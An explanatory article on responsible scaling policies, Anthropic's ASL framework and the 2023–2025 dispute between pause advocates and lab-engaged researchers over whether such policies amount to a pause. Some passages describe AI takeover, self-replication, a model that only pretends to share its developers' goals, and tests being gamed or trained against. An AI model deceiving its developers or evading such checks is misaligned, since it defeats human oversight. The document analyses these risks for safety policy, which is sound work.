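# Responsible scaling policies and the dispute between pause advocates and safety researchers who work with AI companies

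## What is a responsible scaling policy, and who disagreed about it?

A responsible scaling policy (RSP) is an AI company's published statement of which capabilities it can handle safely with its present safeguards, and when it would have to stop until those safeguards improve. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the first on 19 September 2023. A week later ARC Evals, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and is now called METR, described the general idea, hoping other companies would adopt it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with such a policy by December 2025, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

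The proposal divided people who agreed that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe as large as human extinction and that nobody yet knew how to make it safe. Lab-engaged researchers, meaning the safety researchers and funders who work in, advise or cooperate with the leading AI companies, mostly backed RSPs. Pause advocates wanted to halt work on the most capable ("frontier") systems without waiting for further signs of danger. Most of them thought RSPs were inadequate, and some thought they were harmful.

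### Scaling and the call for a pause

Language models have improved largely because developers train them with more and more computing power, or compute. Anthropic (2023), in version 1.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, used "scaling" for any broad increase in the capabilities of AI systems, whether from more compute or better algorithms. Miotti and Wasil (2023), who were critical of the companies, defined the term in *Taking control* as building ever larger, more autonomous and more opaque systems, and considered scaling the main source of extinction risk. Their definition excluded most applied AI research, such as work on cancer detection.

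In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Anthropic's chief executive explained why the company worries about scaling even though it scales its own models. He told the governments present that the compute available for AI was growing eightfold a year, and that general improvement was predictable but the arrival of any specific skill was not. A developer might train a larger model to write better code and find out afterwards that it could also help someone make a biological weapon. Amodei compared this to a car industry in which each new car model had some chance of developing a dangerous new power.

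Calls for a pause drew attention six months before the first RSP. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model available to the public. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, responded with an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include every key actor, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Laboratories and independent experts were to spend the time writing shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors, so that systems would be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". More than 31,000 people signed. The Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) said that the pause would not stop all AI research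 or affect products already on the market.

Some people who wanted AI development to slow down had doubts about the request for a six-month pause. A writer at Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI risk, favored slowing down immediately and was glad that the idea had become far more mainstream in half a year. But the writer thought OpenAI was perhaps the only company that could train anything larger than GPT-4 within six months, so a pause could let its rivals catch up and might intensify the race. The writer also feared that people would dismiss the pause as a performance if the labs went straight back to work afterwards, and preferred instead that each company make a standing commitment to let outsiders audit every new generation of models for dangerous capabilities.

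The letter called for an immediate pause. The alternative that took shape over the following months was a conditional pause, which would begin only when stated danger signs appeared and end once stated safeguards were in place.

### The idea as ARC Evals described it

The definition in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, which ARC Evals first published on 26 September 2023, has two halves. The developer specifies what level of AI capabilities it is prepared to handle safely with its current protective measures. It also specifies the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to go on deploying its systems, or scaling them up, until those measures improve. ARC Evals thought that a good policy should answer questions under five headings:

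- Limits: which observations about dangerous capabilities would indicate that further scaling is unsafe, or strongly might be?
- Protections: which parts of the current safeguards does the developer need in order to contain catastrophic risks?
- Evaluation: by what procedure will the developer catch early warning signs promptly?
- Response: if a model passes the limits and the safeguards cannot improve quickly, is the developer prepared to pause, and to treat any dangerous model with enough caution?
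- Accountability: how can outsiders verify that the developer keeps its commitments, criticise the policy, and see that changes to it are neither rushed nor opaque?

Such a limit is usually called a capability threshold. The tests, called capability evaluations, show whether a model can do a dangerous task, not whether it would.

ARC Evals used bioweapons as an example to explain the scheme. Someone with enough expertise in biology could probably already build a dangerous pathogen, and a future language model might spread that expertise by guiding a would-be terrorist through the laboratory protocols in detail. If a company's tests show that a model can do this, the company needs two different protections.

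To build the model safely, the company needs information security strong enough to stop malicious actors from stealing the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. A thief could run the model without any of the company's restrictions. To deploy the model, the company must also ensure that no user, whether a customer or a member of its own staff, can get help with bioweapons from it. The company might restrict who uses the model and how, monitor that use, or train the model to refuse very reliably.

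A company that cannot control how people use the model must not deploy it, even internally. If it cannot protect the weights, it must secure them as well as it can and develop no further models with such capabilities until its security is good enough. A company with both protections may continue. ARC Evals thought this mattered because the dangerous abilities would probably arrive together with very useful ones, for instance in medical research.

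The post's second example is a model able to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new obstacles without human help. ARC Evals suggested that a developer without adequate security should confine such a model to extremely secure settings, pause further development, or both. It conceded that adequate safeguards for still greater capabilities, such as the potential to cause human extinction, might need advances in basic science whose timing nobody could predict, and that an RSP might commit a company to an indefinite pause until those advances came. It also suggested that companies write some flexibility into their RSPs in case rivals are not holding back, a provision known as a competitor clause.

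ARC Evals hoped to appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it was too early to worry. If the evaluations were accurate enough, development would halt only where dangerous capabilities appeared. ARC Evals admitted that the science of these evaluations was very new, and that reliable tests might not be possible without constant false alarms.

### Anthropic's first policy

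Anthropic wrote its policy with advice from ARC Evals and limited it to catastrophic risks. It defined these as devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by an AI model and impossible without it. The policy centers on a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous pathogens. Each level sets the safeguards that Anthropic must have for models of a given capability.

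| Level | What the model can do | Safeguards for holding the weights | Safeguards for using the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could cause a catastrophe; a chess program, for example | None | None |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous ability, too unreliable to be useful or no better than a search engine; Claude 2 stood here | Security against opportunistic attackers; tests for signs of ASL-3 | Current good practice, such as usage policies and training the model to refuse harmful requests |
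| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows low-level autonomy | Non-state attackers unlikely to steal the weights, and states able to do so only at significant expense | Leading experts try to draw catastrophic help from the model and fail; automated detection of misuse |
| ASL-4 | Undefined in version 1.0 | Undefined | Undefined |

Anthropic counted a model as ASL-3 if it had the dangerous ability either immediately or after extra work costing less than 1% of the original training. A model that refused dangerous requests could still be ASL-3, because a thief could remove the refusals for less than that. For autonomy, the threshold was a 50% success rate on a list of tasks that Anthropic had developed in consultation with ARC Evals. In *Introducing Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), the company went beyond promising to run tests and undertook not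 to deploy an ASL-3 model at all if expert testers found any meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse.

Anthropic's central promise was to pause scaling, or delay releasing new models, whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to comply with the safeguards for the relevant safety level. To notice this in time, it would test its models after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" (a measure that counts better training techniques as if they were extra computing power) and every three months. It aimed to make the tests trigger early, with a margin of about sixfold in effective compute, so that a model could not cross the danger threshold between two tests.

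If a model triggered a test before the next level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training while it analysed the model. If the test proved too cautious, the company could write a better one, update the policy and resume training. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay stopped until Anthropic had defined that level and put its safeguards for the weights in place. If the model had already passed the next level's threshold, Anthropic would lock down the weights immediately, and its leaders would decide whether to delete them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

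Anthropic deliberately put off defining ASL-4. It argued that any definition written in 2023 would not last, and compared the exercise to "building the airplane while flying it". It committed to defining ASL-4, and the tests for it, before it first trained an ASL-3 model, which meant before it continued any training run that had triggered the ASL-3 tests. It initially guessed that an ASL-4 model might be the main source of national security risk in some major area, survive and replicate in the real world, or greatly speed up a hostile AI programme. Safeguards at that level might require methods that did not yet exist, such as showing from a model's internal workings that it was unlikely to behave catastrophically.

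Anthropic could change the policy only with its board's approval, after consultation with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a panel with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic has since revised it, and version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect in May 2025.

### The parties

Most of the argument took place on two websites, the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong. Effective altruists try to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good with their money and careers, and many of them have concluded that preventing an AI catastrophe is among the top priorities. The rationalist community formed around LessWrong, which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 to teach better reasoning. He had already been warning about superintelligent machines for years. Many people belong to both groups, and you can't infer from membership in either one which side someone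 took on RSPs.

ARC Evals began as the testing team of the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, had founded. ARC Evals credited him with much of the thinking behind RSPs. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano (2023) wrote that an immediate pause would be safest in an ideal world, but that companies could defensibly continue if they had a good enough plan to detect and respond to rising risk.

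Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, helped ARC Evals with framing and language. The foundation had roots in effective altruism and was a major funder of AI safety work. Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. In *We're not ready* (2023), he put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90% if developers built sufficiently advanced systems soon and on the current path. Evan Hubinger, a research scientist at Anthropic, helped draft its policy. He had earlier spent three years at MIRI, as he noted in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023).

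The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, is one of the oldest organisations working on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. MIRI (2024) described its leadership as pessimistic about humanity's ability to solve that problem in time. Nate Soares, one of those leaders, wanted an indefinite stop, with no expected date or condition for resuming.

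Conjecture is an AI company in London whose leaders campaigned against the race to build more powerful systems. Andrea Miotti worked there and at ControlAI, a campaign group, where he co-wrote with Akash Wasil. They proposed a worldwide cap on training compute of 10²⁴ operations, which they estimated was roughly the scale of ChatGPT. Only one international consortium would be allowed to exceed it. PauseAI, a protest movement that started in 2023, campaigns for an international halt.

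Two other critics made different arguments. Simeon Campos, who works on AI risk management, compared RSPs with the methods of established high-risk industries. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, questioned whether the policies would ever make a company stop.

### Autumn 2023

- 18 September: the Effective Altruism Forum was holding an AI Pause Debate Week. Bensinger (2023), in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, argued from MIRI's side for a pause on large training runs.
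- 19 September: Anthropic published version 1.0 of its policy.
- 26 September: ARC Evals published its general proposal.
- October: Miotti and Wasil urged the governments preparing for the UK's AI Safety Summit not to rely on voluntary commitments.
- 14 October: Hubinger, posting as evhub, argued that people who wanted a pause should campaign for good RSPs.
- 24 October: *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, an essay by leaders of Conjecture, was drawing replies on LessWrong.
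- 25 October: Campos, under the name simeon_c, posted *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023).
- 26 October: ARC Evals amended its post after criticism from readers, adding a link to Christiano's views.
- 27 October: ministers published the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a page on the safety policies it had requested from leading AI companies. "Responsible capability scaling" was the first of its nine areas.
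- 31 October: Soares reviewed the companies' answers in MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023). He found none of them close to adequate and ranked Anthropic's the best.
- 1–2 November: the summit met at Bletchley Park. On the first day Amodei presented Anthropic's policy to the assembled governments as a prototype for regulation.

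## Is a responsible scaling policy a kind of pause?

An RSP requires a company to stop scaling in some circumstances, so it could lead to a pause. In October 2023, Hubinger argued that good RSPs were the best way to get one. Pause advocates replied that a company is not pausing if it keeps scaling until a test result requires it to stop. Much of the disagreement is about what a company should do while nobody knows whether its next model is dangerous.

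### Hubinger's argument

In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Hubinger welcomed the campaign for a pause because it was building public support for regulation, but he objected that it asked for nothing definite. He wrote that nobody liked the six-month pause in the Future of Life Institute's letter, and that companies and governments did not know how to respond to a demand for a longer pause with no stated end.

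Hubinger argued that a pause, by definition, ends, so anyone who asks for one must have in mind a resumption condition, under which work could start again. An RSP can include that condition as a safeguard a company must have before it scales past a given threshold. Suppose an advocate thinks that nobody should train a model able to copy itself until outside experts can verify its goals. The advocate could campaign for every company's policy to include that requirement. Hubinger sympathised with people who had no resumption condition and simply wanted a stop, but he did not think a stop was realistic yet. He thought even a full stop would most likely come about through RSPs with requirements that no company could meet.

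He also thought that companies and governments give up potential future value much more readily than value they already have. An RSP puts its strictest conditions on models that do not exist yet, so adopting one requires them to give up little today. People who doubt that language models will ever become dangerous can accept it too, as ARC Evals had also hoped.

This makes the promise easy to obtain, but the company may later regret it. Value that lay in the future in 2023 becomes present value when a model reaches the threshold, and by Hubinger's own premise, the company will then be reluctant to give it up.

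His last premise was that early wins build influence. He quoted an essay on political capital, which argued that American presidents gain influence by getting bills through Congress rather than using it up. Advocates who obtained a first set of commitments, even with acknowledged gaps, would be better placed to ask for more. Hubinger thought that voluntary commitments had historically been one of the best starting points for regulation, since governments know what to do when 80% of an industry has committed to a standard and the rest is going ahead without it. This premise rests on an analogy with a legislature, though, and a commitment that a company wrote for itself may add to the company's influence as much as to the advocates'.

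Hubinger then described one way in which RSPs could lead to safety. He did not claim that it would happen by default.

1. Companies commit to stop scaling when their models reach particular capabilities, and to resume only when they meet particular targets for safety and security.
2. While models are fairly weak, capability evaluations do most of the work, by showing that a model could not take over even if it tried. The other safeguards deal mainly with theft and misuse.
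3. For models that might be able to take over, every RSP admits openly that nobody yet knows what evidence would show they are safe.
4. Governments see the system in place at the companies and turn it into binding rules.
5. Researchers work out understanding-based evaluations, which would show that a model is safe by examining how it works inside. Such a test would have to rule out a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals.
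6. Governments require any model that might be able to take over to pass one of these evaluations.
7. Companies either learn enough about the inner workings of their models to pass, or cannot scale any further and have to move resources from scaling into that research.

In this scenario, the long pause comes at step 7. It would have no fixed date and would bind every company, making it much stricter than anything a company had promised in 2023. But it depends on governments having acted at step 4 and scientists having succeeded at step 5. Hubinger was "very worried" that any of the steps could fail. He said advocates should press for evaluations that include fine-tuning (further training to bring out a model's hidden abilities), evidence that companies ran the tests properly, for example from an external auditor, and an explicit placeholder for the missing safety test. He hoped that the government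 versions would be stricter than the companies' own, and said he was not telling campaigners to leave governments alone.

### Karnofsky's compromise

Karnofsky considered an RSP second best to a pause. In *We're not ready* he wrote that if it were all up to him, the world would pause now. He wanted a global pause, backed by regulation, on general improvements to AI beyond the state of the art, production of more of the chips that developers use for large training runs, and new algorithms that could contribute significantly to more capable systems. The pause would end when it was clear how to go somewhat further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and resume before the risk became more than negligible. He thought it plausible that the world should spend decades alternating between pauses and small advances.

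He had not held this view a few years earlier. By 2023 researchers could already learn a great deal from studying existing models, and nobody could easily rule out that a modest increase in scale, or a better way of using an existing model, would cause a catastrophe. Security was also poor. If someone stole a model and its weights spread, other people might later find ways to make it more dangerous, so even a slightly larger model added to the risk.

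Karnofsky hesitated to campaign for a pause because of what the campaign might actually achieve. He feared a "partial pause", which could take several forms:

- Some countries halt and others do not, and many researchers move to where they can go on scaling.
- A temporary ban covers large training runs but leaves out algorithms, chip production and improvements made after training. When it ends, or when someone finds a way around it, progress is much faster than it would have been and the international race is more intense.
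- The rules have so many loopholes that compliance depends on honour. People who worry about the risks drop out of AI development, and people who worry less race ahead.
- Governments pass no rules, or the wrong ones, such as limits on deploying language models but not on training them. The cautious drop out all the same.

He gave two examples of where he would draw the line, though he had little confidence in either judgment. He would probably welcome a moratorium in US law on training runs larger than those behind the best current models, if it had broad public support and was implicitly meant to last until there was a convincing scientific way of bounding the risks. This would hold even if domestic enforcement was weak at first, other countries had shown no sign of joining, and chips and algorithms could keep improving. He hoped that by signaling how serious the threat was, the moratorium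 would lead to progress on enforcement and safeguards. But he thought a pause by executive order would be bad if the next party in power was likely to overturn it, enforcement was spotty, and hardware and algorithms kept improving.

Neither of these pauses limits hardware or algorithms, and enforcement is weak in both. They differ in whether the public supports them and they are likely to last. Karnofsky therefore objected only to an incomplete pause that would probably collapse.

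Karnofsky thought people could support RSPs without sharing his estimate of the risk. Someone who finds the danger far-fetched can agree to stop if a test shows otherwise. People who expect safety research to keep up, partly because better models make better research possible, can agree that scaling should wait if it doesn't. He hoped for support even from people who thought the risk real but small and cared more about keeping the United States ahead. Agreeing that certain conditions would justify a pause does not rule out others. He thought the most valuable step was to get people to agree that preparing for a pause was necessary at all, and the conditions could change later.

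All of these groups were more optimistic than Karnofsky. The compromise offered much less to more pessimistic people, who had to give up their demand for a halt that didn't depend on a test. Some readers also thought he underrated support for what he really wanted. One pointed to surveys suggesting that the public would back a strongly enforced global pause. Another accepted that there was support for a pause on scaling but doubted that there was similar support for one that included hardware, because stopping chip production for more than ten years would effectively dismantle companies like Nvidia.

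In July 2025, when he was working at Anthropic, Karnofsky repeated in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* that if everyone thought as he did, the world would probably pause and then require a really strong safety case before anyone moved forward. But a later comment under *RSPs are pauses done right* quotes him as denying that companies were ever supposed to promise a pause "no matter what everyone else is doing". On that reading, whether a company pauses depends on what its rivals do as well as on its own models.

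### Hardware and unilateral pauses

Christiano's reservations about a pause had more to do with chips. He thought that a global, lasting and well-enforced pause that included a moratorium on producing some types of computing hardware would reduce risk significantly more than RSPs could. He was much less sure about a pause on large training runs in the West alone. Chips would keep improving and accumulating during such a pause, so developers could catch up quickly afterwards. If the compute available for a single run doubled every year during a three-year pause, the first run afterwards could be eight times as large as the last one before it. Some development would also move to countries with laxer rules.

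A critic replied that the companies' scaling attracts investment in chip production, so halting it would also slow the growth of hardware. The critic added that researchers had looked for historical cases of such a catch-up and found none.

Christiano thought that if governments shared his view of the risk, they should already be adopting domestic rules that would often lead to pauses or slowdowns in practice. Such rules might require better security or better risk evaluations before a developer trained a model larger than existing ones, or limit how fast training compute could grow.

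One commenter on *RSPs are pauses done right* ranked a hardcore pause above RSPs, and RSPs considerably above a weak pause, which fits the views of both Christiano and Karnofsky. The hardcore pause would last something like 20 years and would stop the manufacture of the most advanced chips first, then progress in algorithms, and only then scaling. Most campaigners were asking for nearly the reverse order.

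### Who has to show what

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not present its policy as a pause. On a podcast of 6 October 2023, a week before Hubinger's post, he described stopping the technology indefinitely or for a set period as an extreme position that he had some sympathy with but that didn't make much sense to him. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one critic of Hubinger's post complained that frameworks like Anthropic's let companies continue business as usual. Adam Scholl agreed, and quoted an interview in which Amodei said the plan "doesn't slow you down except where it's absolutely necessary".

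Soares thought this was the wrong default. In his review for MIRI, he wrote that developers scale up by default and that even the most conscientious give only vague conditions for stopping. He would find the situation far less dire if they committed to not scaling further unless they really needed to, and listed what would show that they did. Under an RSP, a company with no evidence either way about its next model may start training it, whereas Soares's rule would have the company wait until it could give a reason to go on.

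Soares also put little hope in the last steps of Hubinger's story. He thought a requirement that companies demonstrate they understood their models would be so hard for a regulator to carry out that it was mostly not worth pursuing, and probably not worth having if it interfered at all with a complete and lasting halt. He wanted to put the effort into other technologies instead, such as emulating human brains on computers or enhancing human intelligence. He also asked what would happen after a company's tests had made it stop. If small research groups were not far behind, many other people could soon create the same danger that the company could not fix, and a policy that binds only the company that wrote it would not restrain them.

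Still, Soares called it a good first step for companies to note conditions for a pause. He valued evaluations mainly because they might make it obvious sooner that a shutdown was necessary.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, posting as aaguirre, made a related objection to the word "until", not wanting anyone to presume that a pause would be temporary. A company that promises to pause until its safeguards are ready assumes they will be, but aaguirre argued that making the next generation of systems safe may be impossible. The company would also be judging its own safety under the same competitive pressure that makes it scale. Aaguirre wanted developers to show outside organisations that scaling was safe before they proceeded, and took this to be what the Future of Life Institute's letter had asked for.

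That is a resumption condition, which Hubinger had said pause advocates lacked. A commenter on LessWrong offered another, which was to resume when scientists have a much clearer idea of how to build such systems without a large risk of extinction. The commenter argued that the demand for a pause had to remain vague because nobody could yet turn this condition into a benchmark. Hubinger had much the same problem, because step 5 of his own story depends on a test that did not exist. Greg Colbourn, who wanted an immediate halt, thought companies could stop building larger models now and work out later whether, when and how to restart.

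Miotti and Wasil turned the demand for evidence into a policy proposal. Along with a cap on compute, they wanted companies developing powerful systems to present affirmative evidence that the risk of extinction was below an acceptable level. Under an RSP, by contrast, a company may continue unless an evaluation finds something dangerous. If the evaluations are poor or the results ambiguous, a company can therefore continue under an RSP but would have to wait under Miotti and Wasil's proposal.

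Hubinger accepted part of this. He said he was asking for adequate safety measures, not just the best ones available. An understanding-based evaluation would also put the burden on the developer, since a company that could not pass could not scale. The remaining disagreement was about when the burden should shift. Hubinger would have been very surprised if the next generation of models posed a substantial existential risk, so he was content to rely on capability evaluations for the time being.

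One of Hubinger's readers on LessWrong did not trust anyone's intuition enough to put the chance of extinction below 1% for each tenfold increase in compute. A 1% chance means 80 million expected deaths. The reader agreed that the conditions for ending a pause might closely resemble RSPs, but wanted a moratorium on scaling until internationally acceptable RSPs were in place. On this view, an RSP would be a way to end an immediate pause, whereas Hubinger saw it as a way to bring a pause about.

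### The blanks in the policies

Anthropic had left ASL-4 undefined, and Hubinger wanted every policy to leave the test for the most dangerous models explicitly blank, which he considered honest. Another commenter on *RSPs are pauses done right* feared that this would lead to false confidence, because safety researchers were under growing pressure to produce something measurable and might settle for the measurements they already had instead of the ones they needed.

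The commenter had seen this happen in neuroscience. Researchers record reaction times and brain activity while they change the number of green blocks on a screen, then publish the results as findings about attention. Privately, many of them admit they have no idea what attention is. A company approaching a blank in its policy would feel the same pressure to fill it. A weak test that produced a number would look like understanding to both the public and the researchers themselves.

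Hubinger replied that he was asking for concreteness only where it was possible. He believed developers could already run concrete capability evaluations, and he had been clear that nobody could yet run the corresponding safety tests. People disagreed about whether capability evaluations were that reliable. Hubinger also thought it unfair to criticise his story for assuming a solution to an unsolved problem, since every story of success had to do so, and he invited critics to tell a better one. Another reader answered that fewer critics would point out a proposal's assumptions if they also had to offer an alternative.

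A more practical version of the objection was that companies may choose whatever standard they can meet if they define each safety level only when they are about to reach it. Hubinger thought it was better to wait because a test of understanding written in 2023 would be too easy to game. His critic suggested that a company could specify in its policy now what the future test must achieve, and name sceptical outsiders who would have to approve it. This was a good answer because it doesn't require anyone to know the test in advance, and it takes the decision away from the company that wants to pass.

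### One training run under three policies

Suppose a company wants to train a model ten times larger than its best one, and its RSP sets a capability threshold at which a model could give real help with making bioweapons. The table compares this policy with an immediate pause and an indefinite stop, assuming everyone obeys them.

| What is true of the larger model | RSP | Immediate pause | Indefinite stop |
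|---|---|---|---|
| (a) It crosses the threshold, and the company has the required safeguards ready | The company continues training and may release the model | Nobody trains the model. The safeguards help to make the case for ending the pause | Nobody trains the model, however good the safeguards are |
| (b) It crosses the threshold, and the company lacks the safeguards | The company stops and secures the weights. It resumes once the safeguards are in place, or earlier if it has a competitor clause and uses it | Nobody trains the model, so nobody observes it crossing the threshold. The lack of safeguards is a reason to prolong the pause | Nobody trains the model |
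| (c) It is dangerous because of an ability that nobody tested | The company continues, because no test has given it a reason to stop | Nobody trains the model while the pause lasts. The danger returns if the pause ends on the strength of the same tests | Nobody trains the model, and the danger does not arise while the stop holds |

Hubinger's title best fits case (b), in which the company has to stop and knows what would allow it to start again. Companies hope for case (a), in which an RSP allows them to scale. Christiano acknowledged that the goal was to avoid ever needing the pause. Soares believed that any technical progress toward AI smarter than humans was an unacceptable risk, even for a company in case (a).

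The burden of proof matters most in case (c). Hubinger expected most dangerous abilities to be highly correlated, so that a test for one would give warning of the others, and he thought researchers could check this. A commenter on LessWrong replied that companies trying to pass a test will suppress the specific abilities it measures, which will weaken the correlation. Hubinger's longer-term answer was again the understanding-based evaluation, which would require a developer to know its model well enough to notice a fault that no other test was designed to detect.

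The assumption that everyone obeys favours the two halts. If the pause is only partial, someone outside it can train the larger model in all three cases, perhaps with no safeguards. The RSP has the same weakness if a rival has not adopted one, which is why Hubinger's story depends on governments making the policies compulsory.

### A second look in 2025

Some readers had objected to the title from the start. One pointed out that a pause "done right" ought to work, whereas the most effective known way to pause might still fail.

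At the start of 2025, a reviewer on LessWrong judged *RSPs are pauses done right* mostly reasonable in retrospect. The reviewer rejected the title's claim for voluntary RSPs, because companies seemed unlikely to pause on their own for as long as it took to reach a broadly reasonable level of safety, but thought it could be roughly right for RSPs that governments impose, preferably by international agreement. The reviewer still considered purely voluntary policies useful, at least if a company was open about when it would proceed even though it couldn't do so safely.

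Hubinger answered that he had emphasised regulation about as strongly as he could, because his story included governments stepping in. The reviewer agreed that the post did so, but thought it should have said directly that voluntary RSPs were unlikely to suffice and would not be pauses done right.

The reviewer also thought the plan looked worse than it had in 2023. The reviewer saw no likely path to reasonable policies at 80% of companies if powerful AI arrived soon, and even Anthropic had not yet added requirements for ASL-4. Even if most companies adopted good policies, the political climate made it doubtful that lasting regulation would enforce them on American companies in time. The closest thing to such regulation was the European Union's AI Act, which the reviewer doubted would last because the EU had limited leverage over technology companies.

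## How much risk could such a policy remove?

A company can keep every promise in its RSP and still cause a catastrophe. For the policy to help, a dangerous ability has to be detectable before it does great harm, a test has to detect it, and the developer has to respond in a way that works. Christiano thought these steps could succeed often enough for a very good RSP to reduce the risk by perhaps a factor of ten. One of his readers, who also took the danger seriously, had guessed a factor of about 1.15 and raised it to about 1.25 during the argument.

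These numbers were rough, but they help explain the dispute. If a policy removes nine-tenths of the danger, campaigners might reasonably accept many compromises to get it. Dividing the risk by 1.25 removes only a fifth of it and leaves most of the case for a halt intact.

### Christiano's tenfold cut

Christiano's claim was about very good RSPs, effectively implemented. He did not make the same claim about Anthropic's first policy, although he thought it reduced risk meaningfully. He imagined governments coordinating internationally to regulate AI, with export controls against any country that refused to take part. Because the precautions would depend on a model's capabilities, not its size, they would also cover models with published weights. He thought this would take significantly less political will than an immediate global moratorium, but accepted that people could dispute that.

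He expected a lot of risk to remain even then. He thought it was reasonable to complain that a private company causing a 1% risk of extinction is not "responsible". He added that a more pessimistic person might still see a risk of 10% or more after every developer had adopted a very good policy.

Christiano based the tenfold figure mainly on the chance of getting strong evidence of danger in advance, assuming very good implementation. He thought Anthropic's test threshold for moving to ASL-3 was low enough that the chance of reaching it before an irreversible catastrophe was well over 90%. The standards would have to return "unsafe" in more than 90% of the cases where a system really was unsafe, but they wouldn't have to classify every system correctly.

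His reader found the claim "wild". The reader argued that the outcome depends largely on how hard alignment is, and that the right amount of effort may well be outside the range people would normally put in. Even near-perfect tests would probably lead to a pause of only a few years. During a longer pause, countries might refuse to join or might withdraw, and people would keep finding ways to make already published models more capable. The reader also doubted that anyone could reliably tell safe systems from unsafe ones as they approached and passed human level.

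Christiano answered that a world which had halted a $10 trillion industry for years over safety would be putting in more than a normal amount of effort. He estimated that high and low effort differed by a factor of about a thousand. He thought developers might get several more orders of magnitude of useful work out of AI systems under extreme caution. If alignment remained unsolved, he thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a good understanding of the risk would let the world hold off for many years, until other technologies or institutions changed the situation. He conceded that more than a tenth of the risk might come from cases where the technology had to take a different form, but thought a strict enough RSP could make the dangerous form impractical and push developers towards another.

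The reader thought this was their biggest disagreement, and at first gave a thousandfold increase in effort only about a 5% chance of changing the outcome. The reader raised that to perhaps 20% after noticing a confusion between how much the extra effort would help and how much difference the small community worried about extinction could make to the total risk.

The reader also withdrew a more general argument, that interventions rarely have effects as large as tenfold, and moved from 1.15 to 1.25. Someone had replied with examples of regulation that might have achieved as much, in nuclear power, medicines and workplace safety. One was a Wikipedia figure that fatal workplace accidents were about 17 times rarer in the Netherlands than in the United States. The examples only weakly support Christiano, though, because the person who offered them did not know what caused the Dutch figure, and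 safety inspectors can learn from thousands of accidents, whereas an RSP has to prevent the first one.

For comparison, the reader had forecast that even a strong international treaty would lower the risk of catastrophe only from about 60% to about 50%, a factor of 1.2. In March 2026 the reader added a note to the comment saying they no longer agreed with that forecast, but they gave no new figure and did not mention the estimate for RSPs.

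### A worked illustration

A simple formula shows how people who agree about the danger can end up with such different numbers. Neither side used it, and the values below are only illustrative. Let *R* be the risk with no policy, *d* the chance that a warning comes in time and a test catches it, and *s* the chance that, after such a warning, people respond and the response succeeds. Then:

risk left = *R* × (1 − *d* × *s*)

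For a policy to cut risk tenfold, *d* × *s* must equal 0.9. The product need only be 0.2 to cut risk by a factor of 1.25, and about 0.13 to cut it by a factor of 1.15.

| Chance of a warning in time (*d*) | Chance that the response succeeds (*s*) | *d* × *s* | Cut in risk | What remains of a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | about 10 times | 2% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 5.3 times | 3.8% |
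| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 2 times | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.8 times | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 1.25 times | 16% |

Cutting the risk tenfold requires at least a 0.9 chance that the tests detect the danger (*d*) and at least a 0.9 chance that the response works (*s*). If *s* is only 0.5, even perfect tests can only halve the risk. Raising *d* from 0.9 to 1 would then increase the share of risk removed from 45% to 50%, while keeping *d* at 0.9 and raising *s* to 0.9 would increase it to 81%.

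Christiano's figure amounts to a *d* of about 0.9 and an *s* close to 1, because he assumed very good implementation, which he did not expect by default. He wrote that managing the risks seemed extremely difficult even after they appeared, and that almost all of the danger came from failing to do so. His reader also mainly doubted *s*, even for a well-implemented policy. So the two could agree that tests would probably give a warning and still differ eightfold on how much risk the warning would help remove.

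The formula favors RSPs by assuming that a policy that fails does no harm. Several critics feared that the existence of tests would make people feel safer than they were, which would increase *R* itself.

### What happens after a test triggers

Soares had the bleakest view of how developers would respond to finding dangerous capabilities. In 2023 he wrote that nobody had a workable plan for that discovery. He predicted that developers would either carry on despite the danger or realise they were in deep trouble, slow down a great deal and take some other route. If they carried on, they might train against the tools they used to look inside their models until the tools stopped showing a problem.

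If Soares was right, waiting for the warning wastes time. He wanted people to start work immediately on hard limits on the capabilities of the current kind of AI, and on alternatives to it. Tests could help set those limits and check compliance, though he didn't expect anyone to use them that way. He accepted that seeing what models could do was useful, but thought tests might well miss the real problems and give a false sense of security.

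In his review for MIRI, he wanted governments to have a well-developed plan in case companies identified many risks but could address none of them until long after the technology was cheap and widely available. He thought it fairly likely that careful observers would eventually conclude that the whole modern approach to AI could not scale safely to superintelligence. A company that paused for this reason would have no fix that would let it safely resume the same approach.

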